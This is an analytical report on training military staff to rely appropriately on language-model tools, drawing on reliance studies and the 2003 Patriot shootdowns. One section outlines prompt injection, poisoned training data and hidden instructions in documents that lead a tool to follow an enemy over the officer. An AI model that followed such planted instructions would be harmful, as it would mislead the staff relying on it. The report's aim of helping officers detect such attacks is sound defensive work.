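Using more tools doesn't necessarily expose errors, because the tools can all give the same wrong answer. In *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026), four language models answered 3,000 yes-or-no questions about writing systems, and all four were wrong on 172 of them (5.7%). Asking the same tool again may help even less. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) analysed runs in which GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, answered each of a set of hard science questions 50 times. When at least 80% of its answers to a question agreed, the majority answer was still wrong 48% of the time.

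Disagreement between the tools is more useful. If each tool gets 100 of 1,000 questions wrong and they share half of those errors, they disagree on 100 questions, and the first tool is wrong on 50 of them. An officer who opens the source only when the tools disagree would find those 50 errors in 100 checks, whereas 100 random checks would find about 10. He would still accept the first tool's other 50 errors, on which the tools agree, so his over-reliance would be 50%.

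*Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) supports using a second model to flag answers that may be wrong. Its method scores an answer by the probabilities that another model assigns to it, and this signal worked between models of the same size from different families. The signal was weaker when the checking model was barely better than the first. In one case with a gap of one percentage point, it did worse than chance (0.42, against 0.5 for chance). The method works best when the checking model is the better one, but then the officer could have used that model in the first place.

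Adding weaker checkers can make a group more varied but less accurate. Hossain and colleagues added five small, freely downloadable models to six leading ones, which raised the effective number of judges from 1.9 to 3.8. The mixed group's majority vote was right on 91.5% of the first set of pairs, compared with 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok alone. A weak checker will also object to many good answers, and each objection gives the officer another answer to check.

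When two tools disagree, the officer can't simply side with the one that has the better record. In *The Future of Facts* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash was right more often than GPT-5.4 when the two disagreed, but GPT-5.4 was still right in a fair number of those cases. Comparing tools is also harder in staff work than on tests with fixed answers, because two summaries never match word for word and the officer has to decide whether they agree. If both leave out the same fact, comparing them won't show him that it is missing.

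### What to practise

Every output should carry the name and version of the model that produced it, and this label should stay with the text when someone pastes it into a briefing. Without labels, an officer can't keep a separate record for each model. Mohanty and colleagues' participants could not tell from the output when a face-recognition model had changed. No one has tested whether labels improve reliance on language models, but the results with differently shaped drones and separate voices suggest that a label alone will help little.

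Officers also need to see the tools differ on the same task. Trainers could run 20 documents through all three, have officers predict which tools will get each one wrong, and then show the answers. Only one tool should get some of the documents wrong, and two or three should get others wrong. No one appears to have tested this exercise. Lopez and colleagues describe a related attempt in which Walliser and colleagues gave people feedback on every component's performance. People no longer trusted all the components equally, but the unreliable one still lowered their trust in the rest. Feedback may therefore need several sessions, which would fit the results of the multi-day experiments.

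The third habit is to check a model's answer against the source instead of a second model. A stock report doesn't share a language model's errors, although it may have errors of its own. The overlap measurements give a strong reason to prefer the source, but they don't cover how officers use it. An officer in a hurry might misread the source, or skip it when he would have made time for a second model.

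A training unit could compare the two habits by randomly assigning officers to check a batch of outputs by opening the source, by asking a second model, or however they liked, within the same time limit. The batch has to include errors that both models make, in about the proportion found in real work. At the rates in the example, 20 random outputs would contain only one such error on average, so the unit would need larger batches or many officers. If trainers planted all the errors in the first tool's outputs by hand, the second model would make few of the same errors and would look like a much better checker than it is.

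## Wartime novelty and enemy deception

Two tools can agree on a wrong answer because they share a weakness or because an enemy has fed both the same false report. In the second case, a reliance cue that worked all year can stop working because the inputs have changed, even though the models are the same ones officers trained on.

War changes a tool's inputs in two ways. It brings cases that exercises left out, such as reports from a unit that has lost its maps or orders that mix two allies' abbreviations. An enemy can also deceive the staff by shaping the inputs so that wrong outputs look right. New cases may or may not affect the cues a staff uses to decide when to trust the tool, but an enemy who knows those cues can target the best one.

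### What a cue is worth

Suppose a tool answers intelligence questions and is right 90% of the time. Its users have learned to look for corroborating reports, which accompany 90% of right outputs and 20% of wrong ones. The worth of this cue is its likelihood ratio:

likelihood ratio = share of right outputs with the cue ÷ share of wrong outputs with the cue = 90% ÷ 20% = 4.5

A ratio of 1 would mean the cue carries no information. To use the ratio, an officer multiplies it by the odds that an output is right. Those odds are 9 to 1 before he looks for corroboration and 9 × 4.5 = 40.5 to 1 once he finds it, so about 2.4% of corroborated outputs (1 in 41.5) are wrong.

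If an enemy plants false reports so that 80% of wrong outputs have support, the likelihood ratio falls to 90 ÷ 80, or 1.125, and 9% of corroborated outputs are wrong. Officers would do almost as well by ignoring the cue, since 10% of all outputs are wrong.

Novelty can do as much damage without affecting the cue. If unfamiliar documents cut the tool's accuracy to 60%, the starting odds that an output is correct fall to 1.5 to 1, and 13% of corroborated outputs are wrong even though the ratio is still 4.5. The table shows the results for 1,000 outputs, assuming the staff passes on every corroborated output unchecked, checks the rest and catches every error in those it checks.

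| | Passed on unchecked | Errors missed | Outputs checked | Errors found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peacetime | 830 | 20 | 170 | 80 |
| Novelty (tool right 60% of the time) | 620 | 80 | 380 | 320 |
| Deception (80% of wrong outputs have support) | 890 | 80 | 110 | 20 |

The staff misses 80 errors in each wartime case, but it gets a warning only under novelty, when its checks more than double and the share that find an error rises from 47% to 84%. Under deception, it has a third fewer outputs to check and only 18% of the checks find an error, so the tool seems to have improved. A staff should therefore be as concerned about a sudden fall in the errors it finds as about a sudden rise.

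A staff could look for deception by also checking a random sample of 100 corroborated outputs. If it treated six or more errors as a sign of deception, it would detect the planted reports about nine times in ten and raise a false alarm about one time in thirty. The checks must trace each report to whoever made it, because an officer who only compares the output with a planted report will find that they match.

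Tracing reports to their sources also shows whether they are independent. Two independent corroborating reports would each multiply the odds that an output is correct by 4.5, raising them to 182 to 1 and leaving about 0.5% of such outputs wrong. If both reports come from the same informant, the second adds no evidence and the error rate stays at 2.4%.

### The Patriot losses of 2003

The US Army's Patriot air-defence system tracks objects by radar, classifies them and can fire at them automatically. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defence secretary, judged Patriot's missile defence in the 2003 invasion of Iraq a substantial success. Patriot units engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending. They also shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado on the night of 22 March and a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April, killing three aircrew.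 In a third incident, a US F-16 pilot fired on a Patriot battery whose radar had locked on to his aircraft, causing no casualties.

No account of these incidents blames Iraqi deception, so the incidents are evidence about novelty. The Defense Science Board found that crews had learned to trust the system's software and that the system operated largely automatically, a design suited to heavy missile attacks. But the war involved nine missiles and about 41,000 coalition sorties. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) traces the trust to the 1991 Gulf War, after which the Army became complacent about the automatic mode. Hawley, an Army psychologist, had warned in 1992 against relying on that mode, and he led the Army's work on Patriot crews after the losses.

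The ratio of aircraft to missiles affects how far crews can trust a track marked as a missile. Counting each sortie once, Patriot units fired at 2 of 41,000 friendly flights, or about 1 in 20,000. Despite this very low error rate, friendly aircraft made up 2 of the 11 US Patriot engagements, or 18%, a figure that Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone* (2011), also by Hawley, reports. If the same units had engaged 900 missiles, the same two mistakes would have been 2 of 902 engagements, or about 0.2%. Crews who had prepared for a missile war had good reason to believe that a track marked as a missile was one, but the mark was much less reliable with so many friendly aircraft in the sky.

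The Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when the Patriot computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the Patriot crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. Their training had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. It had covered generic threats but not the specific threats from Iraq or how to identify false alarms.

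One cue was that the aircraft didn't answer an identification friend or foe (IFF) signal, to which friendly aircraft reply automatically. A missile never replies, so the likelihood ratio of silence is 1 divided by the share of friendly aircraft that fail to reply. With invented failure rates, silence multiplies the odds of a missile by 1,000 if 1 in 1,000 friendly aircraft fails to reply, but by only 50 if 1 in 50 does. The Defense Science Board found that the encrypted form of IFF performed very poorly in the war, as it had in many exercises, so silence was weaker evidence than crews had reason to think.

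Corroboration was misleading in the F/A-18 case. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) quotes a summary of US Central Command's investigation. One battery reported an incoming missile, the command centre accepted the report, and a second battery then reported a missile. The agreement made everyone "increasingly confident" that the missile was real. Hawley attributes the track to radar interference. *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of software in military accidents, explains that Patriot radars could produce false missile tracks when they were close together and following the same aircraft. The two reports may therefore have had a common cause, which would make them much weaker evidence than two independent sightings.

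### Disagreements about the causes

Central Command attributed the loss of the Tornado to a failure of the aircraft's IFF equipment and found no negligence by the Patriot crew, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British inquiry also concluded that the equipment had a fault, unknown to the Tornado's crew, but listed it as one of eight contributory factors. Others included classification criteria too broad for the threat from Iraq, the rules of engagement, crew training and a battery whose communications equipment was still in transit. Caplin (2004), the defence minister who presented the findings to Parliament, said that no single cause was to blame.

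Accounts of the F/A-18 loss differ on whether anyone meant to fire. According to Central Command's summary, the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles. Hawley writes that the officer in charge ordered launchers to "ready" only as a preparation, but a launcher fired at once because the batteries were in automatic mode. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reports that the investigation found that soldiers violated standard launch procedures. Hawley writes that the crews in both shootdowns followed their training.

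For reliance training, the most important question is whether better crews would have prevented the losses. Hawley blames short courses, rote drills and a development process that left most testing until the design was nearly fixed, among other things. *Machine Failing* attributes the losses mainly to that process and argues that more experienced operators probably would not have reduced the risk much, because they had so little time and information. The British inquiry gives some support for training, since it found that the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado if the crew had delayed firing. But a crew that waited in that case would also have delayed firing at a real missile.

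### What the Army changed

The Defense Science Board wanted operators to have more control over engagements, which would require changes to software, displays and training. Hawley's team recommended the same. It also recommended a higher standard of expertise, so that crews could think critically about unfamiliar situations and not just complete drills. The team and the Army's air defence school ran a demonstration course built on deliberate practice, with positive results. Units were later able to buy more training equipment, but the Army did little to adopt the teaching method, which the team considered more important.

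By 2017, Patriot training included incidents like those of 2003 and taught crews to question the system's classifications, but courses had not become substantially longer. Hawley reports that similar mistakes still occurred in operational tests, particularly when unscripted events put crews in situations they had not seen before. Practicing with errors from one war may therefore do little to prevent errors in the next. Hawley's evidence is observational, though, and he did not compare crews who had the new training with crews who hadn't.

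A staff officer has more than a minute to decide and usually isn't firing a weapon, so the case is weak evidence of how often he would accept a wrong output. It is more useful as a warning that people can follow their training correctly and still fail because conditions no longer match it.

### Deception aimed at language-model tools

Much of a language model's input is text written by other people, some of whom may be enemies. *The AI Acquisition Nexus* (Courtney, 2026), a symposium paper by a US Navy officer, summarises the official position. The US defence authorisation act for 2026 required a department-wide policy on threats to AI systems, including model tampering and prompt injection, the use of malicious inputs to manipulate a system's behaviour. In 2025 guidance that also covers poisoning, the contamination of training data, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology acknowledges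 that attacks currently outnumber and overpower the available defences.

Officers need to know which of their checks still work against each kind of deception. The last column of this table is inferred rather than tested.

| Deception | What the tool does | Does opening the source help? |
|---|---|---|
| False reports | Summarises them accurately | Little, because the source contains the same falsehood |
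| Poisoned training data or archives | Repeats falsehoods, or fails on certain inputs | Only if the officer uses a source the enemy hasn't reached |
| Hidden instructions in a document | Follows them instead of the officer's request | Probably, because the summary no longer matches the document |

Hidden instructions are a particular danger to the planning staff, which has learned to pass on single-document summaries unchecked. That rule is based on the tool's low error rate on documents whose authors weren't trying to mislead it.

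Courtney points out that a system could perform well on unfamiliar inputs in tests and still be vulnerable to deliberate attack, because the department's testing process and its security requirements run separately. He recommends requiring simulated attacks in model testing. A headquarters would learn more about the model from these tests, but not whether officers notice when an attack succeeds.

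### Exercises in which the enemy has a say

In a free-play exercise, the officers playing the enemy choose their own moves instead of following a script. They could plant reports, watch what the staff believes and adapt. The argument for free play is that scripted exercises overstate readiness, as Hawley's off-script tests suggest, and that an opponent will find cues the trainers didn't know the staff was using. There seems to be no direct evidence that free play improves reliance on language models.

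Free play also makes results hard to compare, since no two staffs face the same enemy. Trainers can save the false reports from one exercise, mix them with genuine ones, and give the same set to other staffs as a test. An umpire should record where every report came from, so that trainers can calculate the likelihood ratio of corroboration in the exercise and show officers how far it fell.

Unannounced changes in the tool's accuracy train a different skill, noticing novelty. The Navy experiment by Parasuraman and colleagues gives some reason to expect a benefit, because people caught more of the automation's misses when its reliability kept changing. Trainers can switch halfway through to documents that the tool handles badly, then switch back, so they needn't tamper with outputs as they do when seeding errors. If the tool's accuracy falls from 90% to 60%, as in the earlier example, the sequential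 test used for model updates would need about ten checks of uncorroborated outputs to detect the change. A staff that hasn't changed its routine after thirty checks has missed the drop, and one that never returns to its old routine after accuracy recovers has made the opposite mistake.

### Rules for falling back to manual work

A fallback rule specifies when a staff should stop using a tool, for which work, and who decides. After the Tornado loss, Patriot commanders improvised one by putting launchers on standby. The system could stay in automatic mode but couldn't fire until someone had taken a second look. In Hawley's account, this arrangement contributed to the F/A-18 loss, because returning the launchers to "ready" removed the only barrier to firing. The Army later added a Weapon Safe mode, in which operators must explicitly consent to each engagement.

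The same weakness could appear in a headquarters. If a staff suspends automatic forwarding of summaries by disconnecting the tool from the briefing system, a clerk who reconnects it to send one urgent summary may also release all the others in the queue. In exercises, staffs should practise starting and ending a fallback, and approving each output separately while the fallback lasts.

The trigger must also be hard for an enemy to suppress. A rule based on the errors a staff finds in uncorroborated outputs would fail under deception, because deception makes those errors rarer. Six errors in 100 random checks of corroborated outputs would be a better trigger.

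Falling back on manual work helps most against poisoned models and hidden instructions, provided that officers have kept up their manual skills. It helps less against false reports, because officers who read the same reports as the tool may reach the same wrong conclusion, and more slowly. It also sacrifices good outputs: in the deception example, a staff that discarded every corroborated output would lose 810 right ones to avoid 80 wrong ones. Even if its manual work were perfect, this would be worthwhile only if a wrong output did more than about ten times as much harm as a right one did good.

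A fallback limited to the affected work is usually less disruptive than one that covers all work. After the second shootdown, the Air Force withdrew all authority for Patriot units to fire on their own, even in self-defence. Hawley writes that this effectively took Patriot out of the fight, because ballistic missiles often leave too little time to ask permission. No more ballistic missiles arrived, so the rule was never tested.

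### The risk of teaching blanket distrust

The main objection to deception exercises is that officers may learn to distrust everything. In Puppart and Aru's study, trained students rejected more correct recommendations than the control group but did not accept significantly fewer incorrect ones. Their training was only a short text, and repeated deception could plausibly do more harm. Hawley describes a similar danger for Patriot crews, who could be overwhelmed in a mass missile attack if they didn't trust the automation enough to let it work.

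Officers who have seen planted reports support 80% of wrong outputs may conclude that corroboration is worthless. If they then work where nobody is planting reports, they will check all 1,000 outputs instead of only the 170 that lack support. At five minutes each, the 830 extra checks take 69 hours and find 20 errors. An enemy may even try to cause extra checking. By contradicting true reports until only 45% of right outputs had support, an enemy could raise the number of checks from 170 to 575 without causing any new errors.

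Exercises should still include some deception, and this argument is only about how much. Hawley says human-factors specialists can predict what kinds of errors people will make much better than when or how often they will make them. Trainers can therefore choose realistic kinds of deception, but they should tell officers afterwards that its frequency in the exercise is not a forecast. Some sessions should contain no deception, and officers should not know which. If a staff rejects as many correct outputs in those sessions as in the others, it has learned to be suspicious, and its next exercises should contain more honest reports.

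## Teaching one system's errors or habits that fit any system

Officers who trust corroborated outputs are relying on a cue they learned for one tool in one setting, and an enemy or a model update can make it useless. Trainers could instead teach habits that work with any tool, such as opening the source. But cues show a busy officer where to look, which is a large advantage.

A cue doesn't have to be right very often to be worth following. When the cue is right, planning staff who follow it catch 30 more errors a month than they would with the same number of random checks, and when it is wrong they catch 3 fewer. Following it therefore catches more errors on average if it is right more than about a tenth of the time. If an update moved all 48 of the old errors into the summaries, the cue would have to be right more than about a quarter of the time. These figures apply only if officers can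 learn the cue.

### Which errors people can learn

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Accuracy*, used their box-sorting game to test what makes an AI's errors easy to learn. They hired 25 online workers for each version of the game and excluded the lowest-scoring quarter to remove careless players, so the results probably overstate how well the average person would do.

Players earned more when Marvin's errors followed one rule, such as "red and square", than when the errors followed either of two rules, such as "red and square" or "small and circular". Players generally earned less when the boxes had more visible features, which gave them more possible rules to consider. One player, whose Marvin failed on all small circles, first learned to reject the red ones and kept losing money on the blue ones. She made most of her mistakes in the first 45 rounds.

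Random errors were the hardest to learn. In some versions, Marvin failed on 70 to 100% of the boxes that fitted the rule and on no others, and the share of players making the best choice rose towards 100%. In another version, Marvin failed on 85% of the boxes that fitted the rule and 15% of the rest, and the share of players making the best choice stayed near 50%. The pay-offs may explain part of the difference. Accepting a box outside the rule earned 4 cents when Marvin made no errors on those boxes, but an average of 1 cent when it failed on 15% of them (0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 16).

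The planning staff's tool also errs on both kinds of task, in 20% of estimates and 1% of summaries. But trainers can tell officers the rule, which the players had to discover themselves.

They still need a rule worth telling. Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, propose two measures:

- coverage = errors that fit the pattern ÷ all errors
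- error ratio = wrong outputs that fit the pattern ÷ right outputs that fit it

| Pattern | Coverage | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Estimates, before the update | 83% | 0.25 |
| Estimates, after the update | 11% | 0.02 |
| Summaries, after the update | 89% | 0.04 |

Before the update, most errors are in the estimates, and officers who follow the rule "check the estimates" find an error in one of every five checks. After the update, most errors are in the summaries, but only one summary in 25 is wrong, so officers who follow the rule "check the summaries" will usually find nothing.

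Trainers may have fewer good rules to teach as models improve. Stringham and colleagues looked for kinds of school maths problem that a model gets wrong at least a third of the time, which is an error ratio of at least 0.5. They found five for GPT-3.5, together covering 37.6% of its errors, but only one for the stronger GPT-4o, covering 11.2%. Both models are old, and high-stakes work may justify teaching rules with much lower error ratios, as the researchers acknowledge.

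### Experiments on teaching an AI's errors

Researchers use "onboarding" to mean teaching people about an AI before they work with it. In *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*, Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag (2021) tested onboarding with online workers who answered questions about Wikipedia passages. A simulated AI was always right on some topics and always wrong on others. For each of nine questions, workers in the teaching group gave an answer, saw the correct answer and the AI's, compared similar cases and wrote a rule. They then got 15 new questions, with their rules on the screen, and could answer each one themselves or hand it to the AI without seeing its answer.

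The 50 taught workers averaged 58.2 out of 100 for how closely their answers matched the correct ones, compared with 57.6 for 50 untaught workers. The untaught workers could see the AI's answer before deciding whether to use it, so teaching may have a benefit that this comparison missed. Only 25 of the taught workers wrote accurate rules. They averaged 62.8, compared with 53.5 for the other 25, but they may have been more capable workers to begin with. Even workers with accurate rules often failed to follow them.

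Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, supplied the rules instead of leaving people to work them out. An algorithm found groups of cases where people misjudged when to use the AI, and a language model described each group in words. The researchers tested these rules on two tasks with real AI systems. Some participants learned the rules beforehand, while others got only a recommendation on each case to use or ignore the AI.

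| Accuracy | Finding traffic lights in blurred photos | Exam questions with GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 79.0% | 72.9% |
| Person alone | 78.5% | 52.8% |
| Person with AI, no rules | 77.2% | 75.0% |
| Person with AI, after learning rules | 82.6% | 74.4% |
| Person with AI, recommendation on each case | 81.4% | 69.8% |

On the photos, learning the rules raised accuracy by a statistically significant 5.4 points. People also took less time per photo (5.9 seconds against 7.8) and used the AI's answer more often. On the exam questions, the rules made no difference. Mozannar and colleagues suggest this was because GPT-3.5 had much more knowledge than the participants, and because its explanations sometimes expressed uncertainty, which already showed people when to doubt it.

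Stringham and colleagues suspected that the measure was also to blame, because someone who knows that the AI will probably fail may still be unable to answer the question. They repeated part of the exam-question study with the same rules and asked 20 people to predict when the AI would fail. After the teaching, 18 of the 20 predicted its failures better. The study had no control group and used the same questions before and after, so some of the gain may come from practice.

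Some people also applied the rules to cases they didn't fit. On questions about moral scenarios, accuracy at predicting failures fell from 64% to 12%. An officer taught to check "estimates from conflicting reports" could make a similar mistake with a summary of one document that quotes two conflicting reports.

Knowing a tool's errors can also help people prevent them. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021) describes a strategy game in which researchers planted failures in the players' AI. One version stopped attacking if an enemy was in the bottom-left quarter of the map while the player had an odd number of marines. Players who understood this could lure the enemy elsewhere. A sergeant who knows that a tool drops the last rows of long fuel tables can split the tables before he enters them, which he wouldn't learn to do from a general checking habit.

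All this knowledge is specific to one model and can go out of date when the model is updated. For the photo task, Mozannar and colleagues first had 25 people work with and without the AI to find out which rules to teach. After an update, someone would have to check which of those rules still held and look for new ones.

### Judging before seeing the answer

An officer who writes his own rough estimate before he reads the tool's can keep doing so when the model changes.

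In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca and colleagues tested this and two other ways of making people think before they accept advice. They analysed results from 199 Americans recruited online, who looked at pictures of meals and chose which high-carbohydrate ingredient to replace, and with what. A simulated AI was right about the ingredient 75% of the time. Some versions showed its advice and an explanation immediately. Others made people answer first, wait 30 seconds or click a button to see the advice.

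| Choosing the ingredient | Advice shown immediately | Answer first, wait or click | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed wrong advice | 64% | 48% | – |
| Right answer when the advice was wrong | 8% | 27% | 49% |
| Right answer on all questions | 56% | 57% | 42% |

The extra step reduced over-reliance by 16 points but barely changed overall accuracy. A quarter of the questions came with wrong advice, so a 19-point improvement in accuracy on those should have raised overall accuracy by almost 5 points. Overall accuracy rose by only 1 point, which suggests that people did about 5 points worse when the advice was right. This is a rough calculation from adjusted averages, but people seem to have become both more discerning and more suspicious of the advice. The results didn't differ significantly between the three methods, so they don't show that answering first is best.

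People rated the versions with an extra step as more complex (2.95 against 2.64 out of 5). They weren't significantly less willing to use these versions, but people who liked a version more tended to do worse when its advice was wrong. The benefit was clearer among people who enjoy demanding thought. When the advice was wrong, their share of fully correct answers rose from 2% to 11%. The share among the others rose from 3% to 6%, which could easily be due to chance.

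Later results are less encouraging. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a 373-person experiment in which three such methods failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of ways to improve reliance on AI, reports mixed results, including several studies that found no benefit. Trattner describes experiments by Gajos and Mamykina in which people who decided first and then saw an AI's recommendation and explanation learned no more than people who were told only whether they were right. Deciding first may therefore protect a decision without improving the officer's own judgment.

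Judging first also takes time. In Swaroop and colleagues' timed puzzles, people who answered first took about a third longer. A summary would add even more time, because an officer has to read the whole document before writing his own. Judging first therefore suits a few important estimates better than 800 summaries.

### Tracing, recomputing and sampling

*Verified, not generated* (2026), a paper on AI-written study materials, points out that claims are easier to trace to their sources when a tool works from a fixed set of documents. The checker then needs to compare the output with only those documents, though this still takes time and knowledge of the subject.

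*Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (2026) reports the results of tracing 15 claims in its own first draft. One claim contradicted its source, and four went further than the evidence. This is one author's self-reported result, and it doesn't show how often officers would find such errors in a language model's output.

Officers may want another model to do the tracing. In *GhostCite* (2026), 13 language models judged whether references were valid and were right only 38% of the time on average, worse than guessing. Newer models do better on a related task but still miss errors. In *Beyond fabrication* (2026), which examines numbers in papers written by AI research agents, Claude Opus 5.5 accepted 19 of 53 claims that could not be traced to their stated source. Of the 52 claims that both Opus and a stricter checking program accepted, 51 were traceable, but these were only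 54% of the traceable claims, so a person would have to check every claim that the two did not both accept.

Such programs can be fast. *RefVerifier* (2026) reports a median processing time of 634 seconds per manuscript and a median of about 60 claims, or roughly 10 seconds per claim. This excludes the time a person spends reading the results. The program was also overcautious. It rated 25 of 118 claims "partially supported" when the human reviewer considered them fully supported, and an officer would have to resolve each of those.

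An officer can quickly check a fuel table by adding up the rows in a spreadsheet and comparing the result with the tool's total. The two totals may still match if the tool copied the wrong stock figure, so he also has to trace the figures back to their source. None of these studies tested whether teaching people to recompute figures reduces over-reliance.

The studies also did not test random sampling as a habit. An officer could use a random-number generator to pick which summaries to trace, and the results could show that a cue has stopped working.

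None of these habits guarantees a good check of an estimate. *Ascertaining Learning* (2026), an argument about university mathematics, distinguishes tasks with a limited check from those where checking requires almost the same competence as doing the work. An officer can confirm that every report cited in an estimate exists and says what the tool claims, yet miss that the estimate gives too much weight to an unreliable informant. To catch that error, he needs training in intelligence analysis as well as in checking.

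### Three policies for the planning staff

The staff could check every summary, follow their old cue, or follow the cue and also check a random tenth of the summaries. The table assumes that every check takes 5 minutes and finds any error.

| Policy | Checks a month | Hours | Errors missed before the update | Errors missed after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check everything | 1,000 | 83 | 0 | 0 |
| Check estimates only | 200 | 17 | 8 | 32 |
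| Check estimates and a tenth of summaries | 280 | 23 | about 7 | about 29 |

Checking everything protects the staff whatever the update does, but takes five times as long as checking only estimates. Sampling catches few additional errors. Its main benefit is that the average number of errors found in summaries rises from 0.8 a month to 3.2, while staff who check only estimates find none in either case.

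If the staff spreads its 80 monthly checks evenly, the sequential test described earlier would take over five weeks to detect the change.

Sampling should therefore be heaviest just after an update. With updates every three months, the staff has 240 sampled checks to use between updates. It could do 160 of them in the first week, which would take each of its 24 members about half an hour and cover most of the roughly 185 summaries the tool produces in a week. If the error rate had risen to 4%, the staff would probably notice within the week, after missing about 1 wrong summary, compared with about 36 under even sampling.

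This schedule works only if the staff knows when the model changes. With the remaining 80 checks spread over 12 weeks, detecting an unannounced update would take more than three months. A staff that can't rely on its supplier to announce changes should spread its checks more evenly or do more than 240.

### A lasting routine and a dated briefing

Officers need cues for choosing which outputs to check and habits for finding the mistakes in them. A course can therefore teach one routine for every tool and add a short briefing on the version in use.

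The routine would have four parts:

- for an important estimate, write a rough answer before reading the tool's
- trace the main claim to its source, and to whoever made the report if an enemy may have planted it
- recompute totals and trace the figures behind them
- sample work that the staff would otherwise pass on unchecked, most heavily after an update.

Officers would practise this in every refresher. Exercises should require them to mark the supporting passage or show the calculation, as Trattner's untested theory suggests.

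The briefing could be a version of Hatherley's update card, with the date of the test added. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) similarly proposes telling users how an AI performs on different groups of cases. The card should also give the number of outputs behind each error rate, because finding no errors in 20 summaries is weak evidence that summaries are safe.

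Trainers should add only one or two simple rules, with examples of where each applies and where it doesn't. They should then test officers on both kinds of example, because half the workers in the first onboarding experiment drew the wrong lessons and people in the later one misapplied some rules. Officers should keep the card in view so they don't have to remember rates that will soon change.

The card expires when the model version changes, even if nobody has written a new one. Until trainers have tested the new version, officers should keep checking the estimates, because the old cue may still be right, and should also sample the summaries heavily. If the sample shows errors have moved, the commander can order more checks of summaries without waiting for the new briefing.

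How much training time each part deserves depends on the tool and the work:

| | More time on the current version's errors | More time on general habits |
|---|---|---|
| Model updates | Rare and announced | Frequent or silent |
| Cost of a check | High | Low |
| Cost of a missed error | Low enough to accept some | High enough to check almost everything |
| Errors | Concentrated under a simple rule | Scattered |

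The time a check takes can matter as much as the error rate. If a check takes 5 minutes and the error rate is 1%, checking every summary is worthwhile only if a missed error would waste more than about 8 hours of work. If the tool linked each claim to its source and cut the check to 30 seconds, that threshold would fall to 50 minutes. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem. An armed force might therefore benefit more from a tool that makes sources easy to open than from another hour of training.

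None of these experiments compared the two kinds of training across a model update. An armed force could randomly assign officers to equal hours of training on one version's errors, on general habits, or on both, then test them before and after an unannounced change of model. The officers trained on errors should perform best before the change if cues help, and their performance should drop the most afterward if the new model makes different errors. The test would need a time limit, because without one officers could check everything, and knowing where to look would give them no advantage.
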